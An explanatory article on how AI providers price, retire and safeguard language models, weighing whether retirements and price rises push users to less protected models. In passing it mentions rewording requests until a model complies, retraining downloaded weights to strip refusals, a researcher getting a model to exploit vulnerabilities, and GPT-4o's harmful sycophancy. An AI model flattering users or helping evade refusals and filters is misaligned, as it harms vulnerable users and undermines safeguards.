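# Do model retirements and price rises push AI users toward weaker safeguards?

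## How AI models are priced, retired and protected against misuse

Companies that train large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually sell access to each model for a year or two, occasionally for only a couple of months, before replacing it with a newer one that may cost more or less. Users can then move to the successor, to a competitor's model, or to a model that anyone may download. The competitor's model or the downloadable one may have weaker protections against misuse and harm. How often users move to weaker protections, and whether this makes AI use less safe overall, depends partly on what companies charge for, how much warning they give before withdrawing a model, and which protections are part of the model itself and which are part of the service around it.

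### Tokens, list prices and ways to reach a model

Providers measure text in tokens, which are usually parts of words, and publish list prices per million tokens. The rate for output (everything the model writes) is higher than the rate for input (everything the user sends, including documents). In early December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from Hydrogen, at $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output, to Carbon, at $4.00 and $20.00, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a feed that collects Google's announcements to developers.

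A user's bill depends on the number of tokens used as well as the list price. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and Google bills Carbon's thinking as output. Suppose a user sends Carbon a 2,000-token contract with a question about it. With a 500-token answer, the request costs 1.8 cents. If Carbon first thinks for 3,000 tokens, it costs 7.8 cents. Google has warned customers that Carbon has the same rates as Argon, the model it replaces, but can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, so a bill can rise even when the rates don't. Discounts can lower the bill. Google halves the rate for jobs that can wait about a day, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, and charges a twentieth of Carbon's normal input rate for text it has already stored from an earlier request. The cost per finished task is therefore a better guide than list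 price to whether a change will drive a user away.

Most people use AI models through an app such as ChatGPT, free or for a monthly subscription, and the company decides which models appear in the menu. Developers instead use an API, a paid interface through which their software sends requests, and pay by the token. They can buy access from the model's maker, from a cloud host such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, or through a router such as OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one account. A company can retire a model from its app and its API at different times. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but will keep it available through the API until January 2027.

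The remaining option is to download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it on one's own hardware. Users then pay for machines, electricity and labor instead of paying per token. This works only for open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights. Closed models stay on the servers of their makers and licensed hosts. Google Cloud, among others, also hosts several open-weight models and sells access to them like any other model. A customer who moves to an open-weight model may therefore be running it privately or using a hosted service, and the difference matters a great deal for safeguards.

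### From active to retired

OpenAI sorts its API models into three states. An active model has no announced shutdown date, while a deprecated model has one but still works. After shutdown, requests for the model through the standard API fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's public schedule, adds a "legacy" state before deprecation for models that will get no more updates. From the retirement date, Anthropic's API returns a "not found" error, and software that still requests the retired model stops working.

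The notice period between deprecation and retirement varies widely. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants and image generators, while previews may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it. GPT-5 and its smaller versions got six months, from June 11 to December 11, 2026. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that four older models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, would shut down on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, half the stated minimum unless OpenAI counts them as specialised variants, and OpenAI gives no reason in its schedule. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep a model running after shutdown.

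Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It used to give some models much longer, including about six months each for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, but all six announcements since December 2025 have given 60 to 62 days. Customers get an earlier indication because Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model, generally a year after launch. That date passed in October 2026 for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. The model is still active, but Anthropic could now retire it with 60 days' notice.

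Google's notice periods are less predictable. Google Cloud's rule in May 2026 set no fixed number of months' notice. Google would announce a Gemini model's retirement date once the next stable version was out, and block new access one month before that date. On its separate API for developers, recent notice periods have been short. Google gave Gemini 2.0 Flash about three and a half months' notice, from February to June 2026. In September it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, adding that the models "are not deprecated" and would run until further notice. Six weeks later it deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash with 29 days' notice, according to Releasebot. On December 1 it gave 14 days' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, which had gone on general sale on October 13.

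In these recent cases, though, the old model name still works, and Google sends the request to the successor and bills it at the successor's rate. So a Google customer who does nothing stays with Google, under whatever safeguards the newer model has, while an Anthropic or OpenAI customer who does nothing gets an error and has to choose a replacement. Rerouting should cause less displacement (moves to another provider that would not otherwise have happened), at least among customers who aren't paying attention. However, Google warned users of Gemini 2.5 that the successors handle some requests differently, which can break existing software.

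### Cloud hosts keep their own calendars

Customers who use a model through a cloud company may lose access to it earlier or later than its maker's retirement date. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*, which covers other companies' models, lists some retirement dates for Claude models that are months earlier than Anthropic's and others that are months later. In its June 2026 schedule, Microsoft planned to drop GPT-4.1 three months before OpenAI's shutdown date.

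| Model | Retirement on the maker's API | Retirement on another host |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | January 5, 2026 | August 1, 2025 (Google Cloud) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 19, 2026 | May 11, 2026 (Google Cloud) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | April 20, 2026 | August 23, 2026 (Google Cloud) |
| GPT-4.1 | January 14, 2027 | October 14, 2026 (Microsoft) |

The GPT-4.1 date follows Microsoft's general rule of setting a model's retirement 18 months after launch. From the twelfth month, only existing customers can use the model. Amazon changed its rule in 2026. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most models launched on Bedrock since September 7 get six months' notice, and the rest get 45 days.

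For earlier models, Amazon allows at least six months before retirement. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* says customers should expect higher prices, set by the model's maker, after the first three months. *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a post on the personal blog Barking Iguana, reports $6.00 / $30.00 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this period. The price rise is part of the retirement here, so a customer who leaves in month four could be counted under either.

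A successor may also be unavailable where a customer needs it. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* on Google's forum, a developer of a family wellness app asked what to do because the app's data had to be processed in Canada and the recommended replacements seemed to run only elsewhere. Google Cloud made Gemini 3.8 Flash available for processing in Canada on November 9, 2026. Until then, a developer in that position had a reason other than price to look at other companies' models.

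Hosts retire open-weight models too. On July 21, 2026, Google Cloud gave three months' notice that it would retire 16 of them, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, and OpenAI's small gpt-oss model. For each, it listed a way for customers to deploy the model themselves. Customers can't do that with Claude 3 Haiku or any other closed model.

### Why providers retire models

Companies give two main reasons for retiring models. The first is that every model they offer occupies specialised chips, even if few people use it. Anthropic says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases", and Google gave much the same explanation when it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models. The second is that the successors are better. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they retire models as "safer and more capable" ones arrive.

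The capacity argument is plausible, given how fast the companies now release models. The safety argument needs qualifying, because a safer successor protects only the people who move to it, not those who leave for a less guarded model. Anthropic concedes part of this. The drawbacks it lists for its own policy include the burden on users who value a particular model, the loss to researchers who need old models for comparison, and risks to safety and to the models' welfare.

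Sometimes the old model is itself a safety risk. OpenAI's exception for safety and compliance covers that case, and Microsoft similarly reserves the right to an "emergency retirement", with shortened notice, if a model has security or compliance problems.

### The layers of safeguards and who controls them

Protection against misuse comes in layers. Makers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon. The effects of this training are stored in the weights, so every copy of the model has them, but anyone who holds the weights can train the model further and weaken or remove them. Outside the model, a provider can run filters, which are separate programs that check each request and answer and block some of them. It can also monitor traffic for patterns that no single request would reveal. Because it knows something about its customers, it can check ages, ban accounts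 and limit risky capabilities to people it has vetted.

Google Cloud's documentation describes several of these outer layers. Companies that resell Gemini can now attach an anonymised label for each end user to their requests, so that Google can trace a violation to one person. Without the label, Google might have to act against the reseller's whole project. Google offers versions of Gemini 4 for defensive cybersecurity work only to customers on an approved list. Anthropic runs a similar programme on the same platform, which lets verified organisations use models such as Claude Opus 5 without the default limits on security work that could help attackers as well as defenders. Access to the same model thus depends on who the user is, which is possible only while users have to go through a company rather than run the weights themselves.

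Customers decide whether to use other layers of protection. An organisation can switch on Model Armor, Google's filter for prompts and responses, for the traffic that passes through its gateway. Google also sells a check for agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. Before the agent uses a tool, the check compares the proposed action with what the user wanted and with the organisation's rules. It has worked with other companies' models and with models that customers host themselves since October 2026. A firm that moves its customer-service agent to downloaded weights can therefore rebuild some of the protection it loses, if it is willing to pay.

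| Safeguard | Maker's API | Open-weight model on a commercial host | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present; the maker can revise them | Present, unless someone has retrained the model | Present until the user removes them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The maker decides | The host or its customer decides | Only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring | The maker can do it | The host can do it | Nobody outside can do it |
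| Age checks, vetting and bans | The maker can impose them | The host can impose them | Nobody outside can impose them |

Someone might ask an open-weight model, whose maker also sells access to it, for a program that collects the passwords saved in strangers' browsers. On the maker's API, the model may refuse. If the user rewords the request until the model complies, a filter may still block the answer. If the filter misses it, monitoring may detect the repeated attempts, and the maker can close the account.

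A commercial host runs the same weights as the model's maker, so the model should refuse about as often. Any further protection depends on the host and on the business that built the app. The filter may be off, and the maker may never see the request. The host may also monitor some models more closely than others. Google Cloud introduced per-user labels for Gemini and for its video generator, Veo, but did not extend them to the open-weight models it also sells. A strict host could equally protect a model better than its maker does.

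When a model runs on the user's own machine, its refusals are the only obstacle to misuse. The user can retry as often as they like without anyone noticing, or download a copy that somebody else has already trained not to refuse. A small business that runs the same weights to sort invoices may never need the other safeguards that a hosted service adds. But those safeguards provided most of the protection against someone trying to steal passwords, and the model's maker can't restore them later. OpenAI can shut down a model on its API early if it proves dangerous, and Google Cloud can switch off a hosted copy of DeepSeek, but neither can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

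## Three views of what retirements and price rises do to safety

People disagree about what users do when a company withdraws a model or raises its price, and about whether anyone is less protected afterwards. On the displacement view, users who lose a model or can't afford its successor move to alternatives with weaker safeguards. On the upgrade view, most users move to a safer model, and keeping a flawed one running is the greater risk. On the attraction view, users leave because they can now get cheap, capable models that they control, and they would do so regardless of which models providers retired.

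Nobody seems to have published a full defence of any of these views as applied to retirements and prices. The strongest case for each has to rely on arguments about related questions, such as age limits on chatbots, and on what companies and customers say about their own decisions.

### Displacement

The clearest published account of the mechanism is *Government Has a Choice*, in which the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) opposed plans to ban children from AI chatbots. He expected a teenager who lost access to ChatGPT or Claude to turn to open-source models on a laptop or to "offshore services with no safety teams at all". The big companies have their problems, he wrote, but they employ safety staff, direct suicidal users to help and have reputations to protect.

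Researchers at New York University made a similar argument in Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), citing some evidence from pornography sites. After Louisiana and other US states required age checks, some users hid their location and others moved to sites that ignored the law. Users in Britain made the same shift within a month of the country enforcing its own rules. The researchers feared that age checks on chatbots could end up "driving children to products with the least protection".

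The analogy with retirements is loose because a ban closes every law-abiding service to a child at once, while a retirement removes one model and leaves its successor and competitors that have their own safeguards. A retirement should therefore push a smaller share of users to services without safeguards. Some users who lose a model do move to another that has safeguards. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. According to Kilo (2026), a company that makes a rival coding tool, Windsurf then discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep its users from leaving.

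For businesses, a retirement can cause displacement by removing the advantage of keeping their current model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy Teammate*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Flo Crivello, founder of the AI assistant startup Lindy, said that models interpret the same instructions so differently that Lindy spends about $10,000 re-tuning its prompts for each major release. A customer can avoid that expense as long as the old model works. Once the provider retires it, the customer has to pay for some re-tuning even to adopt the successor, and may as well compare competitors at the same time. Crivello also finds that open-weight models behave much like Claude, which would make it easier to switch from Claude to one of them.

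Individual users have other reasons to leave. In *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a heavy user complained that the company's newer models manage people instead of solving problems with them. "If a new model is truly good enough, users will migrate," the user wrote. A user in another thread, *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, was keeping a subscription only for the older models. Neither argued that people would end up somewhere less safe.

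Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-4o's admirers disliked its successor partly because of added guardrails, which check for signs of health problems and discourage close relationships with the chatbot. People who leave for that reason will presumably look for a service without such guardrails.

The displacement view is most persuasive here because the people who leave, even if they are few, may include those the guardrails were meant to protect.

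Some users who leave an app keep using the same model. When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noted that it was still available through the API and thought a small, determined group of users might keep using it that way. Anyone who does so through another company's app gets that app's age checks, if it has any, instead of ChatGPT's.

Lindy is the best-known case of a customer leaving over price. In NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), Lindy's Crivello said the company had spent more on Anthropic than on payroll. Lindy moved all its traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4, which was "just 10x cheaper". Crivello would go back if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*.

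Lindy's move is weak evidence about safety, however. An American company hosts the model for Lindy, so the service may have its own safeguards. Crivello wants the United States to ban Chinese models, including the one he uses, and says he adopts them only because his competitors will. But his reasons are that Chinese companies copy American models' outputs, that the models follow Chinese censorship and could give China influence over the American economy, and that America should protect its own AI companies, and he doesn't complain that the models refuse too little.

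### Upgrade

OpenAI officials come closest to holding the upgrade view. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, they said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to push users to safer alternatives. In public, OpenAI (2026) attributed the retirement to low use and its wish to "focus on improving the models most people use today".

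One can add to this argument that an old model keeps the faults of its training, while its maker can train a successor to avoid problems discovered since. If the company offers the successor but keeps the old model available, the people most attached to the old model will keep using it, and in GPT-4o's case some of them were the people it was harming. Retiring the model ends their access too, frees the chips it runs on, and probably saves the work of testing and monitoring an extra model for safety.

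Some critics of sudden retirements accept part of this view. In Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, the journalist Casey Newton called for at least several months' notice before a model is retired, except for models that pose a risk of catastrophic harm.

One objection is that a company can sometimes repair a model instead of retiring it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, after a researcher got the model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no way to check citizenship, so it switched the model off for everyone. According to Kilo, it restored access 18 days later with a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, so users didn't have to move to a successor.

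A filter works best against requests it can recognise. GPT-4o's problem was harder to isolate because the warmth and agreeableness that people loved also made it dangerous. OpenAI withdrew an especially flattering update in April 2025, but The Decoder notes that the version it restored was still sycophantic. Retirement may be the only reliable remedy for a fault like that.

The successor's safeguards can also change. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" in its newer models. That might keep some users from leaving, and many of those refusals may protect nobody. But if OpenAI also loosens useful safeguards, moving users to the newer models will improve safety less.

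The companies also say little about the users they lose. The drawbacks listed in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) don't include users moving to a less careful provider.

### Attraction

Many people in the industry explain the move to open-weight models without mentioning retirements. In *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026), Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes the move to cost, capability and the availability of open models. A company that runs a model on its own machines can also keep its data to itself, though Atalan says suitable hardware costs around $30,000. He expects businesses to use any model that is "cheap and capable enough" and runs locally, whichever country it comes from.

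Eugene Cheah, whose company Featherless hosts about 30,000 models, told NPR that many customers are content to use models slightly less capable than the best. He compared this to choosing a Honda over a Ferrari. An analyst at OpenRouter told Quartz (2026) that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes new open-weight models from American companies too, namely Nvidia and the startup Thinking Machines.

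Others care more about control. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, complained that AI companies charge too much and haven't made clear how they will protect their customers' intellectual property, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026). Kilo stresses permanence, saying that "weights don't have change-of-control clauses", which let a supplier end a contract when its customer changes hands.

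The timing of the growth gives this view some support. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that use of open models on OpenRouter jumps when new ones come out. This would be expected if new models attract users, but he didn't check whether retirements also had an effect. The investment firm a16z, which also studied OpenRouter data, found that people who adopt a model late are less loyal than its early users and will "jump to the next model du jour" if it doesn't meet their needs. These late adopters might well have left a retired model even if it had stayed available.

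Most of these sources have a commercial interest in this question. Palantir competes with the AI companies that Karp criticises, Featherless hosts open models, and Kilo's product lets customers switch between models. Their accounts of why customers move may still be right, but none of them shows that customers would have moved regardless of which models providers retired.

Kilo's own argument partly supports the opposite view. Its examples include Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to stop supplying the coding company Cursor, and the closure that month of an OpenAI service that many small businesses' automations relied on. If such events make developers distrust hosted models, then past withdrawals are part of why open weights attract them. A study of any single retirement would miss a firm that downloads a model today because of an event last year.

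New use of open models is also easily mistaken for departures from closed ones. Atalan warned against describing the trend as a wholesale migration, since a company might use an open model for one task and Claude for another. According to Fortune (2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, found that the recent growth of open models had not yet reduced businesses' spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

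### When does a retirement do net harm?

The displacement and upgrade views can both be right about the same retirement, because some users may leave while others move to the successor. Whether overall harm rises depends on how many users do each and how much their risk changes.

Let *m* be the share of the old model's users whom the retirement displaces. Let r_old, r_new and r_dest be the expected harm per user on the old model, its successor and the destination model. Harm here includes harm to other people, and the unit might be serious incidents per 100,000 users a year. Before the retirement, average harm is r_old. Afterwards, a share *m* of users face r_dest and the rest face r_new, so the change is:

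change in harm per user = m(r_dest − r_old) + (1 − m)(r_new − r_old)

The first term is the cost of displacement and the second is the effect of the upgrade, which is negative when the successor is safer. If the destination is more harmful than the successor, the retirement does net harm when:

m > (r_old − r_new) / (r_dest − r_new)

In an invented example, expected harm is 20 on the old model, 10 on the successor and 60 on the model that displaced users switch to. The threshold above which retirement raises average harm is 10 divided by 50, or 20% of users displaced. Displacing 5% of users lowers average harm by 7.5, and displacing 30% raises it by 5.

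The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous the destination is. With the other two invented figures unchanged:

| Expected harm on the destination model | Retirement does net harm if it displaces more than |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% of users, so never |
| 30 | 50% |
| 60 | 20% |
| 110 | 10% |
| 1,010 | 1% |

So a retirement can improve safety overall even if everyone who leaves ends up slightly less protected. It can also reduce safety when only one user in fifty leaves, if the model they switch to is dangerous enough. If the successor is no safer than the old model, the retirement does net harm whenever it pushes any users to a more harmful model.

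OpenAI's figure of 0.1% for GPT-4o is the share of all ChatGPT users who still chose the model each day. It indicates how many people the retirement directly affected, but it is not an estimate of *m* because it doesn't measure how many of them left. People who stay with an old model until it is retired are probably more attached to it than most users, so *m* could be high among them even though they are a tiny part of ChatGPT's users.

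Counting the customers who switch is also not enough to measure how much risk shifts. Lindy was one customer, but when it switched to DeepSeek, all of its users' requests moved too. A firm that moves only its invoice-sorting to an open model shifts little of the risk.

The formula also assumes that the people who leave are much like those who stay. If those who leave are more vulnerable or more intent on misuse, the average understates the damage. If harm in the invented example rises by 90 instead of 40 for each displaced user, the threshold falls from 20% to 10%.

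### Users who would have left anyway

Some of a retired model's users would have moved to the same destination without the retirement, so the retirement didn't cause any harm they come to there. Their expected harm is r_dest in either case, so the calculation of the retirement's effect should exclude them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of a model's 100 users have switched providers six months after its retirement, and that 25 of them would have switched anyway. The retirement displaced 5 of the 75 who would otherwise have stayed, so *m* is about 7%, well below the 20% threshold. Someone using the raw figure of 30% would have concluded that the retirement did net harm.

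The attraction view therefore matters even to someone who thinks open-weight models are dangerous. If it is right, *m* is close to zero and retirements are mostly upgrades, however many people are leaving. Nobody can observe what users would have done otherwise, so the best substitute is probably to compare them with users of a similar model that stayed available over the same months. If a retirement makes someone leave a year early, it causes only that year's extra harm.

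### Price rises

When a provider raises a model's price and changes nothing else, the users who stay have the same safeguards as before. The upgrade term disappears, which leaves:

change in harm per user = m(r_dest − r_old)

When only the price rises, any displacement to a more harmful model increases harm, because no safety gain offsets it. A price rise is therefore harder to defend on safety grounds than a retirement that displaces the same share of users. If a provider retires a cheap model and charges more for its successor, the upgrade term applies again, but the higher price may also raise *m*.

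Jon Gordner, who runs the software startup Comment.io, told NPR that he stays with Anthropic and OpenAI because their models make fewer mistakes and their subscriptions are heavily discounted. Once the discounts end and his price rises, he expects to start evaluating Chinese and open-source models.

Some customers will just use less AI. Uber's chief executive said the company was having to adjust after spending its annual AI budget in a quarter, and PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* describes companies cutting back. Lower use can offset the harm from displacement. In the invented example, a price rise that displaces 5% of users adds 2 to average harm. If another 10% stop using AI and face no comparable harm elsewhere, average harm falls by 2. But the formula leaves out the benefits those users lose. Other customers may move to the same provider's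 smaller model and keep most of its safeguards.

### Where the views part

Four questions separate the three views:

1. **Did prices rise?** A wide gap between American and Chinese prices isn't enough, since it can open up because the Chinese models got cheaper. Lindy left because Claude cost too much, which doesn't show that Claude's price had gone up. What matters most for displacement is the cost of the cheapest model with good safeguards.
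2. **Did users leave because of the retirement or price rise?** On the attraction view, most would have left anyway. On the upgrade view, few leave at all.
3. **Is the destination less safe?** Windsurf steered its users to Gemini, Lindy chose a Chinese model on an American host, and Geist's teenager runs a model on a laptop with nobody watching. These destinations could have very different values of r_dest.
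4. **Would a cheap, safeguarded model have kept them?** Crivello says that lower prices would bring him back. They would do less for a company that wants to keep its data on its own machines, and nothing for someone who left because of the safeguards themselves.

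## Did the cheapest closed models become more expensive?

The cheapest closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all more expensive for part of 2026. Anthropic's cheapest model now costs much less than its cheapest did in 2025, at least for short prompts. OpenAI's and Google's cheapest current models still cost more than their equivalents did in October 2025. The newer models are much better, but a company that only needs to sort invoices may not benefit from the improvement.

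Input and output prices don't always move together, so the table also gives the monthly bill for a workload of 1 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens. A company would use that much if it had a model answer a million 1,000-token customer emails a month with 200-token replies. On Haiku 3, the input costs $250 and the output another $250.

| Small-tier model | Date of price | List price | Monthly bill |
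|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 / $0.60 | $270 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | $0.10 / $0.40 | $180 |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | $0.05 / $0.40 | $130 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Early 2026 | $0.20 / $1.25 | $450 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | July 2026 | $1.00 / $6.00 | $2,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna after the cut | July 30, 2026 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $440 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $200 |
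| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.25 / $1.25 | $500 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku at launch | November 2024 | $1.00 / $5.00 | $2,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku after a cut | December 2024 | $0.80 / $4.00 | $1,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | $1.00 / $5.00 | $2,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | October 2026 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $200 |
| **Google** | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | February 2025 | $0.075 / $0.30 | $135 |
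| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | July 2025 | $0.10 / $0.40 | $180 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | $0.25 / $1.50 | $550 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | $0.30 / $2.50 | $800 |

In *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, Willison (2025) compared the three companies' cheapest models in October 2025. Anthropic's cheapest, Haiku 3, would have cost nearly four times as much as OpenAI's or Google's for this workload. Willison had hoped for a Claude model that could compete on price, and Anthropic took another year to release one.

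OpenAI's prices have changed the most. The bill more than tripled between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.6 Luna, which according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* "roughly corresponds to the nano model tier", cost about five times as much as GPT-5.4 nano for its first three weeks. On July 30, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026), which brought the bill back to GPT-5.4 nano's level. GPT-6 Luna then halved it in September.

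Luna's launch price probably hurt few customers, because OpenAI was still selling GPT-5.4 nano, an older and cheaper model.

### When a retirement raises the price

Anthropic never raised the price of Haiku 3. It launched Haiku 3.5 at four times the price, and later Haiku 4.5 at the same level, but customers who were happy with Haiku 3 could keep using it until 2026. Anthropic retired Haiku 3.5 on February 19 of that year and Haiku 3 on April 20, and recommended Haiku 4.5 as the replacement for each. From April 20 until Haiku 5.5 came out on October 7, the cheapest Claude model on Anthropic's API cost four times as much as it had in early April. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card from August 31, lists nothing cheaper than Haiku 4.5 on any platform.

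A Haiku 3 customer with the workload above saw their monthly bill rise from $500 to $2,000, even though no model's list price went up. Over the 170-day gap, the extra cost was about $8,400. Customers who used Haiku 3 through Google Cloud had until August 23, so their gap lasted only about six weeks.

Those customers could have avoided the increase without leaving closed models. In May, the same work would have cost $450 on GPT-5.4 nano and $180 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But switching also costs money, and Lindy's $10,000 for re-tuning its prompts is more than this customer would have lost by staying with Anthropic. A customer with ten times the traffic, however, would have lost $84,000 by staying.

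Google's retirements in 2026 raised some bills even more. On June 1, Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite and pointed users to 3.1 Flash-Lite or 3.5 Flash. The price of Flash, the tier above Flash-Lite, had risen from $0.10 / $0.40 for version 2.0 to $0.30 / $2.50 for 2.5 and $1.50 / $9.00 for 3.5. A customer who moved from 2.0 Flash to the newest Flash would have paid 18 times as much.

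| Old model | Replacement named by its maker | Bill before | Bill after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Haiku 4.5 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Haiku 4.5 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite | $135 | $550 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1 Flash-Lite or 3.5 Flash | $180 | $550 or $3,300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5 Flash-Lite | $800 | $800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 Flash | $3,250 | $1,500, then $3,000 from January 2027 |
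| Claude 3 Opus | Opus 4.8 | $30,000 | $10,000 |

As the last three rows show, retirement doesn't always raise prices. Customers of Claude 3 Opus, once Anthropic's flagship, now pay a third as much for its replacement. Google reroutes requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a smaller model with the same text rates. In this record, the large increases affected users of the cheapest models.

Developers expected Google's price increase. In *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, a thread on Google's forum, one company asked for another 6 to 12 months of Gemini 2.0, or a successor at a similar price. It used the model to read scanned documents, extract data and write summaries. In its own tests, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash were both 91% accurate. After the company trained both on its own examples, 2.0 Flash reached 99% and 2.5 Flash reached 96.5%. Output from 2.5 Flash would have been about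 six times as expensive.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite costs about the same as 2.0 Flash, but some developers didn't consider it a substitute. The company in the thread measured it at 87%. Greg_G reported in *Model deprecations and replacements* that it often got stuck repeating itself until it ran out of output tokens. Customers pay for those tokens, so such failures also make the model more expensive to use than its price suggests.

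In September, Google limited the 2.5 models on its developer API to past users. The bill for using the cheapest general-purpose text model open to new users rose from $180 to $550, again with no change to any list price. Google Cloud may have gone further. A customer who posted the thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* had found a retirement date of October 20 on Google Cloud but none on the developer API.

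Some OpenAI customers will soon face a milder price rise. When OpenAI retires GPT-5's smaller versions on December 11, a GPT-5 nano customer who moves to GPT-6 Luna will pay $200 instead of $130. But a GPT-4o mini customer who makes the same move in January will save $70.

### List price and cost per task

At $200, Haiku 5.5 appears to cost less than Haiku 3 did, but the size of the saving depends on how many tokens it uses. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) ran the same long prompt through the tokenizers of Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, the programs that split text into tokens, and found that Haiku 5.5 used about 1.25 times as many tokens. If that ratio holds for the whole workload, the bill is about $250. This is still half the cost of Haiku 3, assuming that Haiku 3's tokenizer produced roughly as many tokens as Haiku 4.5's does.

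Reasoning could add more tokens. Haiku 3 didn't reason before answering, and users can't turn reasoning off in Haiku 5.5. With the larger token count, the workload has 250 million output tokens. If reasoning raised that to 750 million, Haiku 5.5 would cost as much as Haiku 3 did. That is an extra 500 tokens for each of the million emails, which isn't much for a model that reasons by default.

Users can limit the thinking by choosing a lower effort setting, and the difference is large. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. On Haiku 4.5 the drawing cost 0.76 cents. Haiku 5.5 charged 0.09 cents at low effort and 3.4 cents at maximum effort, when it produced more than 67,000 tokens. So a model with a tenth of the list price can cost an eighth as much as its predecessor or more than four times as much. (The new drawings were also far better.)

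Long prompts are another exception. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, both rates rise fivefold, to $0.50 / $2.50, once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. GPT-6 Luna's surcharge starts at 272,000 tokens and is smaller, at $0.20 / $0.75. Suppose a law firm sends a bundle of contracts that Haiku 3 would have counted as 150,000 tokens and wants a 1,000-token summary:

- Haiku 3 would have charged 3.9 cents.
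- Haiku 4.5 charges 15.5 cents.
- Haiku 5.5 charges 9.7 cents, if it counts 1.25 times as many tokens.
- GPT-6 Luna charges about 1.6 cents, if its token count is similar to Haiku 3's.

This firm still faces the price gap from April, because the cheapest Claude model costs two and a half times what it did before Anthropic retired Haiku 3. Haiku 5.5 also counts more tokens for the same text, so a document of just over 80,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5 can trigger the higher rate on Haiku 5.5.

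Customers can also reduce the bill. Anthropic takes up to 90% off for text it has stored from an earlier request and half off for jobs that can wait. Haiku 3 customers who move to Haiku 5.5 and send the same long instructions with every email might pay much less than $250.

Companies often describe falling prices in terms of cost per task. OpenAI says that the reduced GPT-5.6 Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

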